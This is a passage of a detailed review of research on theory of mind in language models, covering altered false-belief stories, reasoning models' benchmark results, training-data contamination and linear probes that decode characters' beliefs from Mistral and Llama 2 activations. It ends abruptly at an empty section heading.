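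Almost every model failed each of the two stories about a flower in plain view. De Haan and colleagues argue that these changes seem trivial to people only because people picture the scene, whereas a language model has to work out in several steps that Adu will see the flower when he walks in. Yet the same models had no trouble with the see-through box, perhaps because Jake's story states that you can see what is inside, while Adu's leaves the reader to infer that he can see the flower. That would fit the earlier finding, from tests of Ullman's own variations, that models do better when a story spells out such inferences.

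The stories themselves may also be at fault. Ullman added that his character looks around the room. The new versions omit this but keep his closing remark that the character doesn't know what happened while he was away. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the chest and the suitcase treats this remark as the key point, calls the story a classic false-belief task and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries don't always reveal what produced an answer. Still, some people might also answer "the chest", and nobody tested the new stories on people.

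Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. De Haan and colleagues interpret this as a gain in robustness. In their view, the model could already solve the problems, and reasoning made it more likely to find the solution. They give the example of a box that Jake filled and labelled himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that the label would override Jake's memory of what he had put inside. When asked why, it changed its answer and gave good reasons.

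Claude's reply to the follow-up question began "You're right to question this!", so it seems to have taken the question as a sign that it had made a mistake. With only two possible answers, that hint nearly gives away the right one. Claude with its reasoning off also differs from the model before reasoning training, which outsiders cannot use. De Haan and colleagues concede this, and also that they cannot quantify the effect. Their interpretation draws on research into other kinds of problems, which found that reasoning training makes models better at finding solutions that the untrained model could already reach with enough attempts.

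For a larger sample, De Haan and colleagues turn to benchmark results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. BigToM, the collection with Noor and the milk pitcher, no longer separates the models, because all of them, with or without reasoning training, score at least 93% on a corrected version. FANToM uses conversations that some characters partly miss, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a story correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44% on it and R1 scored 38%, while GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason, scored 11%. De Haan and colleagues think such strict scoring rewards consistency. However, o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored only 2% even at its highest effort setting.

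ParaphrasedToMi, a rewritten set of Sally-Anne stories, reports scores for true and false beliefs separately. As o3-mini's reasoning effort went from low to medium to high, its score on false beliefs rose from 63% to 91% to 99.5%, while its score on true beliefs fell from 66% to 39% to 29%. The average stayed at about 64%. More reasoning made the model more likely to attribute a false belief whether or not the character held one, so testing only the false-belief stories would have made it look much better at the task.

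Pang and colleagues had predicted this bias for models trained to pass such tests. It isn't universal, though. With more effort, the larger o1 improved from 37% to 49% on the true-belief controls while staying above 95% on false beliefs, but it still failed about half of the controls. De Haan and colleagues' own experiment can't show whether GPT-5 or Claude has the same bias, because its Sally-Anne results cover only false-belief stories, and a character learns the truth in too few of the altered ones.

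Like *Reasoning Promotes Robustness*, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones, using models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, a broad set of theory-of-mind tasks, but worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which is built from conversations between role-playing models. On HiToM, the ordinary models won most of the comparisons. None of these benchmarks measures resistance to altered stories, so the results don't directly contradict de Haan and colleagues, but they make it hard to claim that reasoning training improves theory of mind in general.

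### How much can a model learn from language alone?

Before reasoning training, which comes late, a model has mostly learned which words tend to follow which. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how well models can answer questions about false-belief stories using what they learn this way, and whether such learning could also explain people's answers. They tested 41 open-weight models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

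The test set contains 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. Each passage is an unexpected-transfer story in which an object moves from a start location to an end location while the character either watches or is absent. The versions also vary which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, so that a model cannot succeed by repeating the one mentioned most recently.

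For each passage, Trott and colleagues took the log probability a model gave to the start location as the next word and subtracted the log probability it gave to the end location. The result, the log odds, is positive if the model gives the start location the higher probability. A model counts as sensitive to the character's knowledge if its log odds differ reliably between passages where the character saw the move and passages where she didn't, after allowing for word order and phrasing.

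Sensitivity is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A model that favoured the start location in every passage, but less strongly when the character was watching, would be sensitive and still get every true-belief passage wrong.

Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive, all in the right direction. The best ones, versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, chose the right location 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The 613 human participants, who read one passage each, got 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, although the best models were less than half the size of the largest. Once size was taken into account, neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions made a significant difference.

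Trott and colleagues then used the models to test whether people's answers merely reflect patterns in language. They used each model's log odds to measure how strongly those patterns favoured each location in a passage. If the patterns fully explained people's answers, also knowing whether the character saw the move would not help to predict them. It did help, whichever of the 41 models supplied the log odds, and what the character saw affected people far more than it affected any model. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in human answers between passages.

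Learning from text can therefore produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, though in these models it falls short of human sensitivity. Language may still contain the necessary information. A larger model might extract more from the same text, and the trend with size suggests that it would. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested. They deliberately left out the leading commercial models because the companies disclose too little about how they train them.

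Their other result bears on Kosinski's earlier worry that the word "believes" hints at a mistake. Both people and models were more likely to choose the start location when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than with "John looks for the book in the". This time the human effect fell in the middle of the models' range, so word patterns could explain this small bias in people, though not the main effect. The bias also makes false-belief stories a little easier and true-belief stories a little harder in tests that ask only what a character "thinks".

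### Training data and the newest models

The classic stories are famous, and newer models have clearly learned about them. Claude's remark about a classic false-belief task is one example, and an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides another. In its story, Alice puts her violin in a blue container, and while she is out, her sister moves it to one of three other containers and rearranges all four. The models had to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 cited research findings in 46% to 62% of its reasoning traces, such as the finding that 80 to 90% of people choose the original container. It predicted 80 to 85%, but the real figure was 59 to 71%. GPT-5 apparently overestimated because most of that research used only two containers.

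This shows that GPT-5 was trained on descriptions of the experiments, but not that it had memorised the answers to particular stories. Asking what participants will do is likely to prompt a reference to earlier studies. Still, the example shows that knowledge of the literature can lead a model to the wrong answer when the story is different.

Ullman's variations have been public since February 2023, so later models could have learned from them. De Haan and colleagues changed the names and objects but kept much of his plots and wording, which might not be enough to stop models from benefiting from earlier exposure to his stories. The pattern of results is evidence against simple memorisation. Ullman's paper also contains the plain-view stories and the answers he considered sensible, and a model that had learned those answers should get the new plain-view stories right too. The models may still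 have learned a more general lesson from some of the published variations, such as to trust a friend over a label, and no study has ruled this out.

Researchers vary widely in how well they protect their stories. Nickel and colleagues share theirs only with researchers who ask, while De Haan and colleagues printed theirs in an appendix. Trott and colleagues took their 192 passages from a study published in 2023, and Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used the same passages to test 17 open-weight models in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. Pang and colleagues suspected that developers also train on such tasks deliberately. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a study of how to improve theory of mind with reinforcement learning, warns that simple shortcuts can solve many of the existing tests.

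The best models now match human performance on many theory-of-mind tests with unaltered stories, according to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a harder kind of task, in which a model has to plan actions that will give someone else a particular belief, so reciting a familiar Sally-Anne answer would not help much. On the tasks that involved false beliefs, the reported differences between participants imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was not reliably different from that of people.

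The evidence on how leading models handle altered stories is older and more limited. De Haan had already described the same experiment with the same models in his bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks* (2025), dated 27 August, so the tests probably took place that summer. Newer models have since replaced the ones he used. His results suggest that leading models no longer made the testimony and late-label mistakes by then, at least when they reasoned first, but still missed what a character would notice on entering a room. Each conclusion rests on one or two stories. Most of the new changes that Nickel and colleagues devised, such as the ripening mangos and the gift card, lowered the average score of models from 2023 and 2024, but their study doesn't show whether these changes would lower a reasoning model's score.

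## Reading a character's belief from a model's activations

The tests described so far measure only a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues looked for the character's belief in the activations of two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Mistral got most false-belief questions wrong, yet a probe of its activations could often identify what the character believed. This is the main evidence that a model may track beliefs better than its answers suggest. Both models are small, at about seven billion parameters, and long out of date.

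### One probe for each attention head

The researchers give Mistral one of BigToM's forward-belief stories, such as Noor's, followed by a single statement, for example "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They don't ask a question or tell the model to judge the statement. They record the output of every attention head at the last token (a word or piece of a word), after the model has processed both the story and the statement. They chose attention heads because these move information between token positions.

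Mistral has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every statement yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers. For each head, Zhu and colleagues train one probe to predict whether the statement is true (the oracle label) and another to predict whether it is true according to Noor (the protagonist label). They describe the oracle label as the model's own belief because the model has read the whole story, but the label records only the story's facts.

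Each probe is a logistic regression, which adds a constant to the weighted sum of the 128 numbers and turns the total into a probability that the label is "true":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here *x* is the head's vector, *w* the weights and *b* the constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. Training leaves Mistral unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A confident mistake therefore increases the cross-entropy much more than a hesitant one.

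A further probe predicts both labels at once. There are four possible combinations of labels, and the probe has a separate set of weights and a separate constant for each. It computes four totals and converts them into four probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

### Many heads for the facts, few for the belief

Probes decode the oracle label accurately from many of Mistral's attention heads, in all but the earliest layers. The protagonist label is much harder to decode. Probes on most heads do no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceed 80% accuracy.

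In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeat the training 100 times, each with a different random split of the data into training and validation sets. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the best head for each kind of probe.

| Label | Best head | All stories | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Layer 14, head 31 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 50 |
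| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 16 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 50 |
| Both at once | Layer 12, head 27 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 25 |

The best protagonist head averages slightly less than the 80% in the main text. This is expected, because the highest of about a thousand scores on one split is usually partly due to luck. The ten best protagonist heads are all in layer 10 and read from the same residual stream, so they probably encode the same information and should not count as ten separate findings.

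The claim that most heads are at chance needs a correction. Bortoletto and colleagues reproduced the experiment and found that some probes scored below 50%, and that Zhu and colleagues' code had raised all such scores to 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting, meaning that the probes had learned accidental features of the training examples.

Overfitting alone would normally lower a probe's accuracy to 50%, but comments on a post on the forum LessWrong, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, explain how it can fall below that. In a small, perfectly balanced data set, any accidental pattern in the training part must be reversed in the rest. BigToM is balanced in this way. The statement about almond milk is true according to Noor in one version of her story and false in the other. If one version lands in the training set and the other in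 the validation set, a probe that has memorised "almond milk, true" will get the second one wrong.

The same memorising gives the right answer for the oracle label, because the pitcher actually contains almond milk in both versions. Zhu and colleagues don't mention keeping the two versions of a story together when they split the data. If they didn't keep them together, the split would have helped the oracle probes and hurt the protagonist probes, and some of the difference between the two would come from the split rather than from Mistral.

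DeepSeek's heads also favour the oracle label, as do both models' heads when the statements are about Noor's next action or when the story reveals her belief through what she does. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same design to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as well as text, and reports that many of its heads, not just a small group, decode the protagonist label.

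### What Mistral answered

When Mistral had to choose between two written options, it got 95% of the true-belief stories right, 33% of the false-belief stories, and both stories in 31% of the pairs. A model that always named what is really in the pitcher would score 100%, 0% and 0%, which is not very far from Mistral's results. Yet the best protagonist head gives the right label for 76% of the statements that follow false-belief stories. Many heads carry the facts and few carry the character's belief, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may lead Mistral to answer from the facts.

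The probes and the questions used different stories, so the results don't identify any particular story in which the probe was right and Mistral was wrong. But if the probe did equally well on the stories that Mistral answered questions about, the probe would be right and Mistral wrong on at least 43% of the false-belief statements (76% minus 33%).

But this comparison gives the probe an advantage, because Zhu and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of this task, whereas Mistral got no examples. Replacing Mistral's answers with the probe's answers from this one head would give many more correct answers on false-belief stories but fewer on true-belief stories, where the probe scores 81% and Mistral 95%.

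Some of Mistral's answers that were marked wrong still identify the character's belief correctly. Zhu and colleagues print the 33 false-belief answers that became correct when they steered the model. In one of these stories, Kofi, a fisherman, has seen clear skies and doesn't notice an approaching storm. Option a) was that he believes the weather is perfect for sailing, and option b) was that he believes a storm is coming. Mistral originally gave the wrong letter but the right belief: "b) Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing (but he is wrong)."

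That answer describes a false belief correctly but gives the wrong letter. The same thing happened in 13 of the 33 answers. In three more, Mistral chose the wrong letter but wrote that the character was unaware of the change or did not know the true state of things. Only the remaining 17 say that the character believes what is actually true. Counting the 13 as correct would raise Mistral's score on false-belief stories from 33% to 46%. The score might rise further, since the wrong answers that steering did not correct may include more of this kind.

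For those stories, Mistral wrote out the correct belief in its answer, so a probe isn't needed to find it. The headline figures therefore overstate the gap between activations and answers, though the gap is still large. With only two options, the wrong letter always stands for the real state, so Mistral first gave the letter for the real state and then wrote out the character's belief.

### The four cases and the 75% line

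To judge whether a probe has found a belief, it helps to know how accurate it could be if the activations didn't represent one. Suppose the activations encoded only two separate facts: whether the statement names what is in the pitcher now, and whether Noor saw the swap. In the table, 1 means yes or true and 0 means no or false.

| Story and statement | Names the current contents (A) | Noor saw the swap (B) | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
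|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap, "almond milk" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sees the swap, "oat milk" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the swap, "almond milk" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses the swap, "oat milk" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The oracle label is A. The protagonist label is 1 when A and B are equal, so neither A nor B alone predicts it. For example, "almond milk" matches Noor's belief in half the cases, and so does "oat milk".

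A linear probe that has only these two facts cannot get all four cases right. It would compute a total *u*A + *v*B + *c* and predict "true" whenever the total is positive. To be right every time, it would have to meet four conditions:

- *u* + *v* + *c* must be positive (she sees the swap, "almond milk").
- *c* must be positive (she misses it, "oat milk").
- *u* + *c* must not be positive (she misses it, "almond milk").
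- *v* + *c* must not be positive (she sees it, "oat milk").

Adding the first two conditions makes *u* + *v* + 2*c* positive, while adding the last two makes it zero or negative, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. Some weights can classify three of the four cases correctly, for example by predicting "true" for everything except "almond milk" when Noor missed the swap.

The resulting accuracy depends on how often each case occurs. Gandhi and colleagues built a true-belief and a false-belief version from every template, and Zhu and colleagues followed each version with both statements. The four cases are therefore equally common, so a linear probe on the two separate facts can reach at most 75% accuracy. To do better, the probe needs activations in which the model has already combined the facts in some way.

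Zhu and colleagues don't make this argument, but they do test their ten best protagonist heads against a 75% baseline, which they don't explain. All ten score above it, but an average of 78.3% is only slightly higher than the baseline, which seems like weak evidence that Mistral combines anything.

The separate scores for the two kinds of story are much better evidence. A linear probe gives A the same weight whether or not Noor saw the swap. A weight that favours "almond milk" helps when she saw the swap and hurts when she missed it, and a weight that favours "oat milk" does the reverse. So a probe with only the two separate facts cannot beat 50% on both kinds of story. The 75% rule above, for example, gets 50% on true-belief stories and 100% on false-belief ones. All ten heads score at least 75% on true-belief stories and at least 70% on false-belief ones, which the separate facts could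 not produce.

The same arithmetic suggests another explanation for why many heads score at chance. When the four cases are equally common and the probe has only the two separate facts, training doesn't find the 75% rule, because cross-entropy is lowest when all the weights are zero and the probe gives every statement a probability of 50%. A head could therefore carry perfect information about what Noor saw and still score at chance on the protagonist label.

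The four-class probe, however, can succeed even if the model doesn't combine the two facts. Each class corresponds to one row of the table and has its own weights. The weights for "sees the swap, almond milk" can be positive for A and B, while those for "misses the swap, oat milk" can be negative for both. Given the two facts separately, this probe could get all four cases right. Zhu and colleagues take its success as a sign that single heads encode both beliefs "in conjunction", but a head that carries both facts side by side would give the same result.

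In their appendix, the four-class probe on head 27 of layer 12 gets both labels right 79.0% of the time, so it gets the protagonist label right at least that often. An ordinary protagonist probe on the same head is not in the top ten, so it scores at most 76.5%. The difference is small and could be noise, but we would expect it if the four-class probe did some of the combining itself.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall. They conclude that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form. But this probe can itself compute the protagonist label from the two separate facts, so its accuracy is even weaker evidence that Mistral had done so. The linear probe provides the best evidence of the three because it can compute the least on its own.

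### How much data the figures rest on

Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on questions about 100 of BigToM's 200 templates and kept those stories out of the probing data. That leaves at most 100 templates, or 400 statements, for training and validating the probes. Each probe has 129 parameters, so it could easily fit chance patterns in so little data.

The paper doesn't state the size of the validation set, but we can estimate it from the published intervals. The 95% interval for the best protagonist head runs from 77.4% to 79.2%. If this is the usual interval for an average of 100 runs, the accuracy on a single split had a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Random sampling would produce that much variation with about 80 statements, a fifth of 400.

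With 80 statements, luck alone can't explain a score of 80%. If all 1,024 heads were useless and independent of one another, the best would be expected to score about 68%. An isolated head at 65% is weak evidence, because luck could produce that score.

The narrow interval is also misleading because it comes from reshuffling the same stories 100 times, which shows how much the result depends on the split but not how much it depends on the stories. Even if all 400 statements were independent, the best head's 78.3% would have a margin of error of about four points, so its true accuracy could be just under 75%. The tests against the 75% baseline treat the reshuffles as new data, and the correction for testing several heads seems to cover only the ten best, not the thousand or so they were chosen from.

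The scores on the two kinds of story, 81% and 76%, are both far above 50%, so the case for combining doesn't depend on that narrow margin. The data show that some heads contain joint information about the statement and what Noor saw, but they aren't good enough to measure precisely how much.

### What the heads might be combining

The two facts that Mistral combines could be about the story's wording rather than about seeing or milk. In most of the stories, including Noor's, the old state comes before the new one, and a final sentence states whether the character noticed the change. All 33 of the false-belief stories discussed above end with a sentence containing "does not". A model could therefore match the protagonist label by combining "the statement repeats the more recent description" with "the last sentence contains a 'not'", without representing Noor's belief.

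For the best four-class probes, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly each word of a story affects a head's activation in the direction that stands for "true for the character, false in reality". The most influential passages were the character's desire and first action, the event that changes the situation, and the sentence about whether the character noticed. These are the right passages for working out the character's belief, but a detector of the phrase "does not" would also depend on them.

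ToMi, an older collection of stories, is more helpful because it has no such final sentence. In one story, Evelyn and Owen are in a cellar with a belt in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The probes classify the action "Look for the belt in the bathtub." They again decoded the oracle label from most of DeepSeek's heads, and the protagonist label from a few heads in the middle layers. In Mistral, heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86.

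So the useful heads do not depend on one phrase. But the researchers trained new probes for ToMi, which could have learned to rely on "exited" instead of "does not see". The two sets of probes found only moderately similar directions. The correlation also comes from four-class probes, which can work without the model combining anything.

Even a head that combines facts about seeing might not represent belief, since the perceptual access rule gives the correct protagonist label in all four cases. BigToM's musician controls could distinguish the rule from belief. If Noor doesn't notice the musician, the rule predicts that she is wrong about the pitcher, but she is still right because the milk hasn't changed. However, Zhu and colleagues describe training and testing their BigToM probes only on stories in which something really changes.

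The combination might even be a by-product that the model never uses. The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes experiments in which linear probes could read XORs from a language model even where the experimenter considered them "clearly not useful for anything." The XOR, or "exclusive or", of two facts is true when exactly one of them holds. The protagonist label is the negation of an XOR, since it is true when both facts hold or neither does, and it is equally hard for a linear probe to read.

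One commenter proposes interference as the cause. An attention head has a limited amount of attention to distribute, so if it carries two facts at once, it may carry each a little more weakly than it would alone. The trace of one fact then varies slightly with the other. A probe can use this variation because the protagonist label equals 1 − A − B + 2AB. The two separate facts supply every term except the product AB, and a faint, accidental trace of that product may be enough for the probe to recover the label.

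This discussion is informal, and its results are mixed. Another participant combined the sentiment of Amazon reviews with whether the name Alice or Bob came first. Probes scored over 90% on each fact but no more than 75% on the combination, and another commenter points out that a probe can reach 75% without any real combining of the two facts. So interference may not produce accuracies like those of Mistral's best heads. One way to find out is to scramble a model's weights and train the same probes again, as one participant did with Llama 2 13B. Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison for Mistral, so it is unclear how close an untrained network of the same size would come to the 78%.

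## Whether decoded beliefs survive controls and changed prompts

Zhu and colleagues probed two models of the same size with a single prompt, so their results don't show whether other models carry the same information or whether it survives a change of wording. Bortoletto and colleagues studied both questions in twelve models, all from 2023. They presented a first version at a workshop as *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024). The full version, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, followed in November 2025 and added a control.

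### From 70 million to 70 billion parameters

Six of the models are from Pythia, a family built for research, and six are from Meta's Llama 2. Each size of Llama 2 has a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, which Meta trained further on example responses and then on human preferences. One Pythia model also has a version tuned to follow instructions. Pythia's training text is public and doesn't include BigToM, whereas Llama 2 was released after BigToM.

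Bortoletto and colleagues used the same stories and labels as Zhu and colleagues, but trained one probe per layer on the residual stream instead of one per attention head. They chose the residual stream partly because it feeds directly into the model's prediction.

Probes for the oracle label came close to 100% accuracy within the first few layers, and even the smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%. The protagonist label became readable only in the middle layers, and the best layer gave about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues think Llama did better probably because it was trained on nearly seven times as much text, though the two families also differ in other ways. Pythia's 60% is below the 75% that a linear probe could get from two facts without combining them, so it isn't evidence that Pythia represents Noor's belief.

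As with Mistral, the probes were more accurate than Llama-2-13B's answers. The model chose the right option in 52% of the true-belief stories and 44% of the false-belief ones.

Accuracy on the protagonist label rose with model size in both families. Bortoletto and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to the base Llama models and a straight line to the chat models, and both fits are nearly perfect. But each fit uses only three models, and the straight line can't continue for long because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

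Further training made a bigger difference in the smaller models. The chat version of Llama-2-7B gained 29 percentage points over its base version and overtook the base 13B model, so the base 7B model must have scored between about 51% and 71%. The gain in the 70B model was marginal. Chat training may help because a base model has little need to evaluate a statement it has just read, while a chat model is trained to respond to what people tell it. After controlling for model size, Trott and colleagues found no reliable effect of instruction training on answers, so the extra decodable information may have little effect on what a model says, though the two studies used different models and stories.

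The tuned Pythia gained up to 26 points, but this figure is hard to interpret. Bortoletto and colleagues describe the tuned 6.9B model as on par with the 12B model, at about 60%. A 26-point gain would put the untuned version at about 34%, well below chance. Either the 26 points come from a single layer rather than from each model's best layer, or much of the gain only brought the model up to chance.

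### Is the oracle signal the model's own belief?

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) describes the oracle label as the model's own belief, the "self" in the title, and Bortoletto and colleagues do the same. The result for the smallest Pythia makes this description hard to accept.

That model has six layers and was too weak to answer the questions. In the true-belief stories, where the right option is what is actually in the pitcher, it chose correctly 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet a probe could classify statements about the pitcher as true or false with 95% accuracy. The question format may explain the low score, since a model this small may not be able to handle a choice between a) and b). Even so, a belief is supposed to guide what its holder says and does, and the model's answers show no sign of that.

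The oracle label is also easy to predict. The true statement always describes the new state, so a model could match the statement to whichever description came later in the story. It might not even need the story, because GPT-4 wrote most of these changes to frustrate the character's plan, and a statement about a storm or the wrong milk may look like the changed state by itself. Probing the same statements with the stories removed would be a simple check.

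As with Mistral, the oracle probes may have benefited from memorised statements if one version of a story was in the training set and the other was in the test set.

These results don't prove that larger models lack beliefs about the stories they read. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that a system may well need to track the truth to achieve other goals, and that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. But a signal that probes can decode from a 70-million-parameter model with 95% accuracy can't settle that question. It is safer to describe the signal as "what is true in the story" than as "what the model believes".

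### What the two controls exclude

A linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even meaningless ones, if it has at least as many parameters as there are examples. BigToM yields only 800 examples, from 200 templates with two versions of each story and two statements for each version. The probes for every model except the smallest Pythia have more than 800 parameters. The probe for the largest Llama has 8,192 weights and a constant, though Bortoletto and colleagues report 16,385 parameters.

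A probe can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy counts only on examples it hasn't seen. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the usual inference that if a probe does well on held-out examples, the model's representations probably encode the property being probed. Bortoletto and colleagues added two controls to guard against memorisation.

For the first control, they shuffled the protagonist labels at random and retrained the probes. Accuracy stayed at chance. They conclude that the probes "cannot learn random label mappings", but the result doesn't show this. Any probe would score at chance (50%) on the test set, even one that had memorised every shuffled label in the training set, because nothing in the training set predicts a random label. The control does rule out a fault in the scoring, and it shows how high the best of 80 layers might score by luck.

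The probes overfit. In the early layers, their accuracy on the protagonist label was below 50%, but it rose to chance when Bortoletto and colleagues stopped training the probes on one Llama model after fewer than ten steps.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, and their version was harder to pass. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a high score on these labels would reveal that a probe had memorised words. An equivalent control for BigToM would give each statement a random label and use it in both versions of the story. This would show how much of the 95% in the smallest Pythia comes from memorised statements. Shuffling every label separately can't show this, because the same statement can then have different labels in the two versions.

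The second control is more informative. Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most across examples, and trained probes on the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 of these. A probe with 100 components has 101 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise several hundred arbitrary labels, though a probe with 1,000 components still could. In general, the smaller probes recovered most of the original accuracy for both labels.

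Memorising probably doesn't explain Llama-2-13B's 80% score on the protagonist label. The twins have opposite protagonist labels, so memorised statements would have lowered the score.

Neither control rules out that a probe is using a surface feature correlated with the label. Suppose it relies on the same wording cues that might explain Mistral's results, a "not" in the last sentence and a statement that repeats the later description. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to these cues as well as to Noor's belief, so accuracy falls to chance whichever one the probe uses. Reducing the activations to a few components may not remove the cues, because "not" appears in half of the stories and could easily be one of the larger differences between them. The controls are therefore not enough to support Bortoletto and colleagues' conclusion that the probes capture structured belief representations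 rather than spurious correlations.

Other studies suggest better checks. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning would reach the right answer. It compared them with BERT, an older language model that saw the text but not the other model's activations. If BERT had done equally well, the wording alone would have been enough to predict the outcome. For false-belief stories, the comparison model would have to be weak, because a capable one could always work out from the text what Noor believes.

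The other approach is to use stories in which the surface features no longer correlate with the label. Kouwenhoven and colleagues chose Trott and colleagues' 192 passages partly because they vary the order of locations. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also confirmed that the scenarios were absent from the training data of the OLMo models they tested.

### Four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues next changed the prompt in four ways without changing what is true in the story or what Noor believes. The original prompt is the story followed by "Belief: Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk." They expected two of the changes to lower accuracy and two to raise it. They plot accuracy by layer but don't tabulate it, so the table here mostly shows whether accuracy rose or fell, not by how much.

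| Change | Example | Expected effect | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Ten meaningless tokens before the statement | Worse | Generally lower | Still high |
| Misleading statement | "Belief: The water valve is closed." follows Noor's statement | Worse | Lower in every model | About 95% |
| Time specification | "In the end, Noor believes …" | Better | Generally lower | Still high |
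| Initial belief | The story says early on that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Better | Higher | Still high |

These results are for Llama 2, and the Pythia models behaved similarly. Bortoletto and colleagues used one random seed, so each curve appears to come from a single split of the data, and small differences between curves could be due to chance.

The misleading statement, which worsened results for every model, adds a distraction and also changes what the probe reads, because the probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the original prompt, that token ends the statement about the milk, which the model has just been able to compare with the story. In the misleading prompt, it ends a sentence about a water valve from a different story. The probe can then label Noor's statement correctly only if the model has carried information about it to the end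 of this unrelated sentence, where that information is of little use.

A model can therefore still have the information when a probe scores low at the last token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which the contents of several boxes change. The residual stream at the final token did not hold the contents of all the boxes. The evidence suggests that the model gathers the relevant information about a box only after a query about that box. If belief works the same way, Noor's belief might be hard to find after the valve sentence even though the model could still use it to answer a question about her.

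The time specification may have failed because of its wording. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to make clear that the statement refers to the end of the story, after the swap. But "In the end, Noor believes" can also suggest that she changed her mind or found something out. (Their own explanation goes astray here. It has Noor miss the swap and then end up believing that the pitcher contains almond milk, presumably a slip.)

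Stating the initial belief helped the probes, whereas Gandhi and colleagues found that the same sentence led many models to answer true-belief questions wrongly. The two studies used different models, but the effects are compatible. A sentence that spells out "Noor believes" makes her initial belief easier for the probe to decode, and a model can represent that belief and still fail to update its answer when she sees the swap.

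Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the models have robust representations of the facts and brittle ones of other people's beliefs. Some of this contrast comes from measuring accuracy, which can hardly change when an easily decoded label loses much of its signal. Suppose a probe's outputs for true and false statements form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If a change of prompt reduces the distance between their centers by a fifth, a probe that scored 98% falls to 95%, and one that scored 80% falls to 75%. If the oracle probe started at 99.9%, a fall to 95% means the distance has shrunk by nearly half.

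### Old probes or new ones?

How to interpret a drop in probe accuracy depends on whether Bortoletto and colleagues trained new probes for each prompt. A probe trained on the original prompt reads the label along one fixed direction in the activations. If it does worse on a changed prompt, the information may still be there along another direction. Such shifts are possible, as *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) indicates. A probe trained on the changed prompt can learn the new direction, so if it also does worse, the information has become less available to any linear probe at that position.

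Bortoletto and colleagues never say explicitly whether they trained new probes for each prompt. In the workshop version, they write that they "repeat our probing experiments" with each prompt, which most naturally means training new probes. Their code would show which they did, but when they last updated its public page, in August 2025, the page contained only an "under construction" notice.

The results also suggest that new probes were trained for the changed prompts. A probe trained on one prompt seldom does better on another, yet accuracy rose when the story stated Noor's initial belief. The 95% accuracy on the oracle label under the misleading prompt is even harder to explain if the old probes were reused, because a direction learned at the end of a sentence about milk would have to work almost perfectly at the end of a sentence about a valve.

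If new probes were trained on the changed prompts, the drops in accuracy mean that beliefs became harder to decode linearly, not just that the direction encoding them changed. A probe used to monitor a model's beliefs during deployment would probably lose more accuracy, because it would have to be trained beforehand and then applied to prompts that were not in its training data. A non-linear probe, or one at another token, might recover some of what the new probes missed.

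### Changed wording and changed facts

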